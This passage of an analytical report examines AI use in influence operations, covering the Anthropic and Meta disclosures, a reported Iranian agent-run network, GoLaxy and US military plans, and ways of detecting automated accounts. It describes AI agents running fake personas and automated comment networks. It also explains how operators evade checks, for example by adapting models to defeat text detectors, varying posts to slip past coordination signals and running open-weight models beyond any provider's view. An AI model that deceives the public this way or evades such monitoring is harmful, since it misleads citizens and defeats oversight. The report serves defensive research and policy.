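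The case is good evidence that a state body used AI to plan influence campaigns, but it only weakly suggests that the body let AI choose their aims. The plans followed an existing state doctrine, and Anthropic's account does not separate Claude's ideas from those the officials typed in. One institution also still used dozens of activists to repackage material for its channels.

Several operations also kept standing instructions in shared files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The people producing the content therefore did not need to coordinate or even know one another. This seems to concentrate decisions in whoever writes the file more than it transfers them to the model.

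Anthropic reports more autonomy in computer intrusions. Some attackers let groups of agents search for weaknesses, break in and steal data from several victims at once, for hours or days, with little supervision. None of the six influence operations worked like that. One possible reason is that success is easier to check in a break-in, where the agent either gets the data or doesn't, than in an attempt to change a country's opinion of its president.

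However, Anthropic only sees people who use Claude, and it publishes the most notable cases. Operators who wanted AI to run a whole campaign would have good reason to avoid a model whose developer can read their requests and close their accounts. The most autonomous operations may therefore be missing from this evidence.

### AI in every network Meta disclosed

Meta can see operations that reach Facebook or Instagram, whichever model they use. It found generative AI in every network it disclosed in its August 2026 report, a clear change from a year earlier. The uses varied widely, and a network counted even if its only known use of AI was for profile photos.

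Meta uses the term "full-stack synthetic personas" for the other end of the range, where AI supplies most of the evidence that an invented person exists. One Russian network invented analysts, journalists and former officials for a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. They had AI-generated profile photos, matching biographies and research articles, and appeared in AI-generated videos. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that supposedly measured how independent each country was, and used it to argue that some countries were losing their sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the EU.

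The personas attracted only a small audience. The network spent about $6,400 on advertising, and about 200 accounts followed its Pages and another 200 followed its Instagram accounts. AI created the personas and some of the messages, but Meta's description does not suggest that AI also invented the index or chose the argument.

A separate network supporting a party in Armenia's June 2026 election used AI to make videos of an invented person whose face matched her profile photo. This would once have taken a lot of manual work.

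Meta considers automated workflows perhaps the most technically significant development. Its main example is the Israeli commercial operation with the AI-written comments, whose operators called their arrangement "Mother-Child". The "mother" accounts posed as local news sources, religious groups and activists, and the automated "child" accounts commented. About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts. Automation saved the operators from answering each post by hand, but the brands and campaigns it served already had a purpose.

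Meta concludes that AI is becoming part of how these operations work, and that they can now make and spread material "with minimal human intervention per unit of output". By that measure, a person who spends all day choosing narratives for 100,000 automated comments has intervened very little. The New York Times left out "per unit of output" when it quoted this passage in its September article on agent-run campaigns, so its version sounds as though people were largely no longer involved.

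Meta says it has not yet seen attackers use agentic AI "extensively at scale", and that human and organisational bottlenecks still limit full automation. This does not rule out smaller trials, or agents whose activity looks like that of a person using good software.

### The Iranian accounts that posed as Americans

The strongest claim about a state's use of agents comes from that New York Times article, republished at length as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). Unnamed US officials told the paper that this was one of the first times agents running on Chinese models had handled "every stage" of influence campaigns, from opening fake accounts to coordinating their messages. The officials were describing Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns together, and the article's "hundreds" of agents also covers all of them. The article calls the campaigns crude.

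A month earlier, Meta had described an Iranian network that closely resembles the one in the article.

| Feature | The New York Times | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Americans | Americans |
| Personas | Ordinary people in major cities | Activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta |
| Content | Popular memes and anti-Republican views | Memes, anti-Republican views, immigration and the Israel-Palestine conflict |
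| Contact with public figures | Tagged journalists and politicians | Tagged journalists and politicians to seek collaboration |
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 |
| Size | Not given for Iran alone | 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts |
| Role of AI | Agents created and ran the accounts | AI generated some of the content |

They are very probably the same network. Two Iranian operations could easily use the same themes and tactics in the same months, but they would be unlikely to also have almost the same number of followers. Of the three Iranian networks in Meta's report, only this one targeted the United States. Still, neither source says they are the same, and the officials may also have known of accounts on X or TikTok that Meta did not count.

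The matching details do not confirm that agents ran the accounts. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, Meta gave information about the operation to US law enforcement, so the officials who spoke to the Times may have got the follower count and the description of the personas from Meta, directly or indirectly. If they did, the details match because they came from the same source, and only the officials and researchers support the claim about agents.

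The officials may have had good grounds for their conclusion. Intelligence agencies can sometimes see an operator's messages or computers, which a platform normally can't. Meta can examine how accounts were registered and how they behaved. But if the operator ran an open-weight model on his own machines, no model developer had any record of his instructions, and Meta might not have been able to tell an agent from a person pasting in generated text. The officials published none of their evidence, so outsiders can't judge how they reached their conclusion.

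Meta's report does not mention agents in the Iranian network, which counts slightly against the officials' account. Its passage on automated workflows uses the Israeli commercial operation as its example, though a state-backed network run by agents would have been the obvious choice. Axios also judged the Iranian tactics not especially novel. Perhaps Meta did not know about the agents, or knew and kept quiet because of an investigation. The officials may also have described the Iranian campaign in terms that fit the Israeli ones better. IntelEye, for example, has admitted to running about 1,000 accounts with agents. The Iranian network that Meta described had 35, few enough for a small team to run by hand.

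Summaries of the article also differ on how much the agents did. Anews writes that they handled "nearly the entire process", while The Jerusalem Post keeps "every stage". The difference matters little, because the stages the officials named begin with creating accounts, and by then someone has already decided to influence Americans and probably chosen a political direction. An Iranian official could have chosen the anti-Republican line and left agents to open every account and write every post. Or the agents could have found that anti-Republican memes gained followers and made more of them, which would mean they had helped choose the narrative. The published reports contain no evidence for or against this second possibility.

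They do not show the success criterion either. The network gained followers, but these may have been only a means of attracting the journalists and politicians it tagged and messaged. If so, it failed, since a Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of the attempts at collaboration succeeded. Meta estimated the campaign's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited", which is still better than most state-backed campaigns achieve.

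It is safe to say that people in Iran ran the network and that AI produced some of its content. AI agents may well have run the accounts, but the only public evidence for this is one set of anonymous statements. Nothing published so far supports the claim that the system chose its own goals or measures of success.

### The Chinese campaign

Much less is public about the Chinese campaign described in the same article. The officials and researchers called it state-backed and said it used agents built on Chinese open models. A Turkish summary, *NYT, İran, Çin ve İsrail'in yapay zekayla etki kampanyası yürüttüğünü iddia etti*, notes that the Times gave no details of the campaign's scope. Al Bayan's *الاستخبارات الأمريكية تفكك شبكة «وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي» إيرانية على وسائل التواصل* reports only that China had "tested" the same methods, which could mean anything from a short trial to a working campaign.

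The published reports do not give enough information to tell which decisions people kept for themselves. They omit the campaign's target, its narratives and the number of accounts and followers. Meta's August report does not fill these gaps, because none of the networks it disclosed originated in China. The use of a Chinese model does not indicate who sponsored the campaign, since the Iranian and Israeli operators reportedly used Chinese models too.

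### What GoLaxy and the US military have said they want

Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing-based company that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, contain more information about ambitions than the reports on this campaign do. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published an analysis of nearly 400 pages of these documents in August 2025. GoLaxy appears to be the company in Krewson's account of Taiwan's 2024 elections.

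The papers describe a system that follows online debate, builds profiles of individuals, writes material suited to them and adjusts it as they respond. GoLaxy had collected data on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The papers also refer to work on Hong Kong and Taiwan. If the system worked as described, it would choose the audience, message and timing, and recommend narratives to its users. Its customers, who apparently included Chinese security bodies, would still set the purpose.

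The papers are good evidence that GoLaxy wanted to build such a system and had gathered data for it. They are weaker evidence that the system worked, because companies tend to oversell their products to customers. A profile of a member of Congress does not show that anyone sent her a tailored message. GoLaxy denied building bot networks or psychological profiles and said its products relied mainly on open data. The Taiwan material comes closest to showing use in the field, but the narratives it recommends may never have been published.

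US Special Operations Command, which carries out much of the American military's psychological operations, has expressed similar ambitions. In August 2025 the Intercept reported on a document listing technologies the command hoped to acquire over roughly the next five to seven years. In one entry, the command asked for a system of several AI agents with specialised roles that could increase the scale of influence operations. It complained that the online environment moved too fast for its staff, and it wanted software that could respond to posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce material for its own side to cite. It also wanted models of whole societies on which planners could test campaigns, roughly as IO Factory does with its simulated users.

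The command's wish list is weaker evidence than GoLaxy's papers because it describes a system the command did not yet have. It doesn't show that a contractor later delivered the system or that anyone used it. A spokesman told the Intercept that the command's AI tools require human oversight and that its online operations do not target the American public.

Human oversight seems difficult at the speed the command asked for. If staff are too slow to answer posts, they are also too slow to approve every answer an agent writes. They could set the objectives and approve a list of narratives beforehand, then let the agents argue within those limits, but the agents would still decide most of what the audience sees. The published parts of the request do not specify who would decide whether the arguments were working.

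## How automated operations are detected and countered

Suppose a social media company in the neighbouring country notices hundreds of accounts attacking the defence pact. It may want to know whether software runs the accounts, whether they work together, and what they are trying to achieve. Answering one question does not answer the others. A weather service can post automatically without deceiving anyone, and trade union members can coordinate to flood a minister's page with posts they write by hand. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, software is supposed to write everything, so an investigator can skip the first question and ask which agents share an operator.

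### Text, account history, coordination and technical traces

Some text detectors measure how predictable each word of a post is to a language model, because models choose likely words more consistently than people do. Others learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Both kinds detect only AI writing, so they also flag honest people who use a model to write in a second language.

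An account's history includes its creation date, profile, followers and the order in which it posts, replies and shares. A program with a simple routine tends to repeat itself. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this by giving each type of action a letter and compressing the resulting string, since a repetitive string shrinks more than an irregular one. Even silent accounts have a history. While investigating fraud, Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably so that they would look older when used. Influence operators also buy old accounts.

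Evidence of coordination comes from comparing accounts. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains the reasoning: legitimate users normally show some individuality, so a group of accounts without any is suspicious. Investigators link each account to the things it has done, such as sharing a particular web page, and then link accounts to one another by how much their actions overlap. The result is a similarity network. Suppose the pact campaign's sergeant and conscript's mother have each shared four web pages, three of them the same. Cosine similarity, a common measure, divides the number they have in common by the square root of the product of their totals:

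similarity = 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75

An ordinary user who had shared four pages, only one of which the sergeant had also shared, would score 0.25 with him. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) uses a weighted version in which rare items count for more, because unconnected people often share popular pages such as a national newspaper's front page. It compares the wording only of posts published within a day of each other. It then removes weak links and poorly connected accounts so that fewer legitimate users come under suspicion.

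Investigators can also compare timing and account names. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched Moltbook for identical posts under different names, agents active in the same ten-minute windows, names that differed only by a number, and agents that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one of these signs, but only 20 showed three or more. A single sign is weak evidence, because two strangers who install the same software might publish the same default post.

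Technical traces are records that the public can't see. A platform can check which devices and connections were used to register a set of accounts, and who paid for their advertisements. A model provider has the instructions the operator gave its model. Meta says it found its latest networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, and that operators find these signals hard to hide completely, even with AI. That may be true, but Meta's report covers only the networks it caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many it missed.

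### How well detectors recognise accounts run by language models

Researchers built detectors for scripted bots in the 2010s. Wang and colleagues trained TRACE-Bot to detect accounts that use language models. It combines profile data, posting behaviour and the scores of two AI-text detectors. They tested it on two datasets. Fox8-23 has 1,140 human accounts and 1,140 bots that posted model-written text on Twitter. BotSim-24 comes from a simulated platform and has 1,906 bots and 1,000 genuine users. For each dataset, they trained it on a random 60% of the accounts and tested it on 20%.

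TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.5% of the test accounts from Fox8-23 and 97.5% of those from BotSim-24. Several older detectors did much worse on BotSim-24. The accuracy of one of them, LMBot, fell from 89.7% on Fox8-23 to 48.5% on BotSim-24, slightly worse than guessing on a balanced test.

Wang and colleagues also retrained the detector with some of the evidence missing:

| Evidence used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
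|---|---|---|
| Profile data only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Posting behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| All of these | 98.5% | 97.5% |

The profile alone did as well as the full detector on one dataset and better on the other. This is a little suspicious because the human accounts in Fox8-23 come from four earlier collections and the profile data include each account's creation date. The detector may partly have learned which collection an account came from. That clue would disappear on a real platform, where operated and ordinary accounts are mixed together.

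*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that random sampling often inflates results on bot-detection benchmarks. It recommends comparing bots with very active human users, who also post a lot but do not coordinate, and testing detectors on later events and different platforms. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that existing detectors often perform poorly on datasets they were not trained on. They therefore trained their own detector on 13 earlier datasets and tested it on two later ones.

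Testing a detector depends on having the right accounts to test it on. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) used Twitter data from 2017 and 2018 and only imitated the effect of a language model. It reported that no public dataset yet contained confirmed, manually labelled bots that ran on language models. Nobody outside the platforms can therefore say with much confidence how often a detector would misjudge the agents that operators use now.

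Text detectors have a similar problem with unfamiliar models. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial subjects, including Brexit and the war in Ukraine, and tested detectors on equal numbers of generated and human posts. A detector trained on examples from the model being tested recognised posts from the standard version of GPT-4o 99.9% of the time. After the researchers adapted GPT-4o to the style of social media, accuracy fell to 71.6%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that they used as sold, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, which is no better than chance.

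Defenders would rarely have the operator's own model to train a detector on. Dawkins and colleagues found that training on a closely related model works less well. A detector's accuracy on one adapted model fell from 86.4% to 78.2% when it was trained on another version of that model, adapted with more examples from the same source. Detectors trained only on standard models scored between 50% and 57% on the adapted ones. In a study with 250 participants, people classified 61.2% of posts correctly when the AI posts came from the standard GPT-4o and 53.9% when they came from the adapted version.

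These results concern single short posts in English. Longer posts are probably easier to classify. Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining text with evidence from accounts and networks.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

A detector can classify nearly every account correctly and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose operators run 1% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of ordinary accounts. It would flag 9,500 accounts run by operators and 19,800 ordinary ones, so about 68% of the flagged accounts would be ordinary.

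| | Operated | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |

Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flagged accounts, or about 32%, are operated. The errors outnumber the successes because there are 99 times as many ordinary accounts to be wrong about. In general, if p is the share of accounts that are operated, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of ordinary accounts it wrongly flags:

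share of flagged accounts that are operated = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

If operators ran 10% of accounts, 84% of those the same detector flagged would be theirs. That share would fall below 5% if they ran 0.1% of accounts.

TRACE-Bot's result on Fox8-23 is close to this example. Its scores correspond to a test on 228 bots and 228 people in which it missed three bots and wrongly flagged four people (1.8%). If 1% of accounts were bots, about 36% of the accounts it flagged would be bots. But four errors are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 4.4%, so the share of flagged accounts that are bots could be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds.

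For 90% of flagged accounts to be operated, the detector in the example could wrongly flag no more than about one in 940 ordinary accounts. A test with 228 people is too small to establish an error rate that low.

Human reviewers could check each flagged account before the platform removes it. Reviewing 29,300 accounts at ten minutes each would take one person nearly 4,900 hours, or about three years of work, and the platform might have to repeat the review every month.

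### How evidence about groups helps

A second, independent clue can greatly improve these numbers. Suppose 60% of the operated accounts belong to a tight cluster in a similarity network, compared with 0.5% of ordinary accounts. If the platform acts only on flagged accounts that also belong to a cluster, it keeps 5,700 of the 9,500 flagged operated accounts and 99 of the 19,800 flagged ordinary ones. Of the accounts it acts on, 98% are operated, but it misses 43% of the operation.

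This works only if the two kinds of error are unrelated. A local news page that reposts agency reports all day might look automated and also resemble other pages that repost the same reports. If 10% of the wrongly flagged accounts belonged to such clusters, 1,980 of them would remain suspects, and the share of suspects run by an operation would fall to 74%.

Groups of accounts also give investigators more to examine. One account that praises a minister at three in the morning may belong to a nurse on a night shift, but it would be much harder to find an innocent explanation for forty accounts that did so on the same thirty nights.

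### What happens to coordination signals when agents vary their posts

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested coordination detectors on campaigns they had created themselves, so they knew which channels belonged to each one. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025. They added invented channels to this data without posting anything on Telegram. A language model wrote the invented channels' posts. Most were ordinary comments on the day's news, and a few promoted a fictional story. They created 20 kinds of campaign, most with ten channels, and generated each kind three times.

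Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Campaigns that suited it | Campaigns that varied more |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | About 0.5 |
| Close timing | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 | 0.63–0.81 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

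Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or close timing each caught only the kind of campaign they were designed for. The most reliable detector compared the meaning of posts. It used a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, whatever their wording, and it matched English posts with Russian ones as easily as posts in one language. It found every campaign that repeated its story often.

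The detector had trouble with quiet campaigns. Despite its high score of 0.94, it ranked a few ordinary channels that closely resembled one another above the campaign. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the operation. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest quiet campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels, or about 32 ordinary channels along with eight from the campaign.

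These errors affected some political groups more than others. The detector flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the Israeli ones. A detector based on wording erred in the opposite direction during the war between Israel and Iran, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so their percentages are rough. The channels most likely to be wrongly flagged were those that relay the same news agencies or repeat one another, which is not deceptive.

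Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulation in which a language model played 100 of the real channels. Every detector failed there. The ordinary simulated channels were about 40 times more similar to one another in meaning than the real ones were, so the whole population looked like one campaign. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want to use simulated swarms to test detectors, and this result suggests first checking that the simulated citizens differ from one another as much as real ones do. Detection could also become harder on real platforms, because ordinary users who write with the same few models may come to sound alike.

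When the simulated channels could see the campaign, some began to repeat its story in their own words, and the detectors flagged several of these as members of the campaign. Real people could be flagged the same way. A father who believes the story about broken promises and tells it to his friends will resemble the accounts that persuaded him. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at account history and at who influenced whom, since the story should have appeared first in the campaign's accounts.

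### Inferring what an operation wants

Investigators can detect automation and coordination from how accounts behave. Inferring the objective behind that behavior is harder because several explanations usually fit. For example, posts that blame the pact for high taxes could come from a foreign government that wants to end it, a party that wants to embarrass the finance minister, or a firm that wants followers it can later sell.

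Investigators can infer an operation's objective more confidently as its posts accumulate, if the objective stays the same. Suppose an investigator considers two objectives equally likely, and each month's posts are twice as probable under the true one. After six months, the odds in its favour are 2⁶, or 64 to 1. If the system switches to the other objective after three months, the first three months favour one objective by 8 to 1 and the next three favour the other by 8 to 1, so an investigator who assumes a single objective is back at even odds. If she suspects a change and dates it correctly, she can reach 8 to 1 for each period. If the objective changes every month, she never gets beyond 2 to 1 for any month.

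Systems that revise their own goals would be the hardest to interpret, because investigators would have to work out how many objectives there were and when they changed, with less evidence for each. A change of story is ambiguous, since the system may have kept its objective and found a better way to pursue it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think advanced monitoring could detect shifts in the narratives that groups of accounts support. That could reveal when the story changed, but not why.

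Frequent changes of story may eventually make an operator's final goal easier to infer than its intermediate objectives. If a campaign complains about costs in spring, broken promises in summer and a drunken allied officer in autumn, all three stories damage the pact with that ally. But they would also hurt a governing party that supports the pact, so the investigator still can't be sure whether the operator's target is the pact or the party.

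Internal records would be better evidence than posts. The operator's instructions show the goal he set, the system's stored plans show its current objective, and the platform's data show whether later posts followed reactions to earlier ones. But if the operator runs an open-weight model on his own machines, nobody else has the instructions or the plans.

### Removing accounts for their conduct

Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour applies to an operation's conduct, whatever its objectives. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues favour the same approach for automated monitoring, because a platform that judges only authenticity and coordination doesn't have to decide what is true. Such a rule also covers a system that changes its objective every week, provided it keeps using false identities.

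The main objection to using coordination as a sign of an automated operation is that genuine movements coordinate too, often in sudden bursts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues accept that it is difficult to distinguish these movements from malicious swarms, and they expect attackers to train swarms to imitate genuine movements. Platforms also have a financial reason to ignore fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue.

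Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), who work on defence research in the Netherlands and Australia, discussed possible countermeasures with ten experts. They rated detection, bans and removing posts as high-risk, because errors may mostly harm vulnerable groups. They also point out that the harm from an influence operation is usually indirect and spread across a society, while a person who wrongly loses an account feels it at once. They still think that doing nothing could be less ethical than acting carefully, and suggest starting with milder measures, such as slowing the spread of harmful posts and teaching users to recognise manipulation.

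Human review is a partial remedy. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that people too easily accept a machine's advice, so a person with the final say may not exercise any judgement. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to let its owner dispute the finding.

Removal also tends to move operations elsewhere. Meta admits that disruption rarely eliminates a threat. After years of removals, the people behind Doppelganger added several smaller campaigns, each with different tactics, to their one large operation. Meta argues that constant pressure lowers the quality and reach of the campaigns. This is plausible, because most of Doppelganger's advertisements never reach a viewer, but several small campaigns may also be harder to connect with one another.

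### Provider bans and open-weight models

A company that hosts a model can close an operator's account, and unlike a platform, it can sometimes act before anything appears in public. Developers can also try to keep propaganda out of their models. Meta says it filters material from known influence operations out of its training data.

Neither measure stops someone who downloads an open-weight model. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small open-weight models, running on ordinary computers, reduced the time and cost of writing short political posts in a persona's voice. An operator who loses one account can also open another with a different provider, and MJ Rathbun's operator was already switching between several providers.

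Bans are still useful because they deny operators the strongest models, at least for a time, and because records from the banned accounts have provided much of the best evidence about how operations use AI. But bans become less useful as open-weight models improve, and much of the detection then moves to the platforms where the posts appear, whichever model wrote them.

### Checking that users are people

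A platform could require proof that each account belongs to a real person, which would make it much harder for one operator to open a thousand accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity among the most promising ways to hinder mass manipulation, though they list serious problems. Millions of people have no official identification. Biometric checks, such as face scans, create sensitive records, and criminals can hijack accounts after verification. Rules that require real names would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, who may have the most reason to hide from a government that could demand the platform's records.

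One proposal is to let people verify their identity and then post anonymously, using cryptography to keep their identity separate from their posts and repeated checks to catch hijacked accounts. Another is to charge small subscription fees. A dollar a month would add $12,000 a year to the cost of running a thousand accounts, which might deter a spammer but is unlikely to deter a state.

Even perfect verification would only confirm that a person opened the account. In "cyborg propaganda", real people post messages that AI has varied, and all of them would pass.

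### An observatory for influence operations

No single platform, model provider or university sees a whole operation, so Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose a distributed "AI Influence Observatory". Academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international institutions would agree on standards of evidence and combine technical signals with the work of journalists and whistleblowers. Approved researchers would study platform data in protected environments. An impartial international body would investigate severe cross-border incidents and publish verified reports, which national regulators could rely on when imposing sanctions.

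Such a body could help ease the shortage of confirmed cases, which makes detectors hard to test. It would also give the public a way to check claims that rest on anonymous officials, such as those about the Iranian agents. But it would depend on platforms and governments for data, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note that domestic politicians are often among the biggest sources of misleading material. Some attackers may also welcome exposure, because reports of fake crowds make people doubt real ones.

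One proposal would combine an observatory with continuous monitoring by platforms under public audit. Platforms that refuse could be excluded from app stores or advertising markets, though its proponents acknowledge that a government could misuse such powers to punish platforms it dislikes. Parts of the audits would also need to stay confidential, since a complete public description of a detector would help the people running influence operations as much as citizens.

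### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to banning manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has prohibited systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to make a decision they otherwise would not have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

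Van Diggelen and colleagues complain that the Act explicitly covers messages with hidden content but not messages whose sender hides his intent. The words "deceptive techniques" may narrow that gap, since an invented sergeant deceives readers about who is speaking. A regulator would still have to prove that the posts changed people's decisions, or were designed to, and that significant harm was at least likely. That would be hard, and an operation that lowers support for a treaty by half a percentage point might well escape the Act.

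Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply in August 2026. Providers must design systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. They must also make generated text, images, audio and video detectable by machine. Anyone who uses AI to produce deepfakes, or to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest, must disclose that use. The duty for text does not apply if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A covert operator who hides the use of AI would break most of these rules, so they mainly affect companies that sell the tools openly.

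The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess risks to elections, public debate and fundamental rights at least once a year. They must include the risks from fake accounts and automated use, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they identify. They must also give approved researchers access to data. Users who lose an account must be told why and can complain, which offers some protection against a detector's mistakes.

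Whether anyone intended the harm matters less under these laws than one might expect:

| Rule | Does it depend on human intent? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | A system's objective or its effect is enough, and the Act's preamble says nobody need have intended the harm |
| AI Act, disclosure of AI-written text | Partly, because it covers text published "with the purpose of informing the public" |
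| AI Act, military exclusion | It depends on the purpose for which someone uses the system |
| Digital Services Act, risk duties | No, because platforms must address foreseeable harm whoever causes it |

A defendant could still have an argument based on the phrase "purposefully manipulative" if the system discovered the technique on its own and nobody had meant it to manipulate. The word "effect" and the preamble both count against that argument.

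The military exclusion is a bigger obstacle. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private contractor. If the neighbour were an EU member, the government behind the pact campaign could claim that its system falls outside the Act. A commercial firm that used the same system for a political party could not make that claim. The Digital Services Act would apply in both cases, because its duties fall on the platform that carries the posts.
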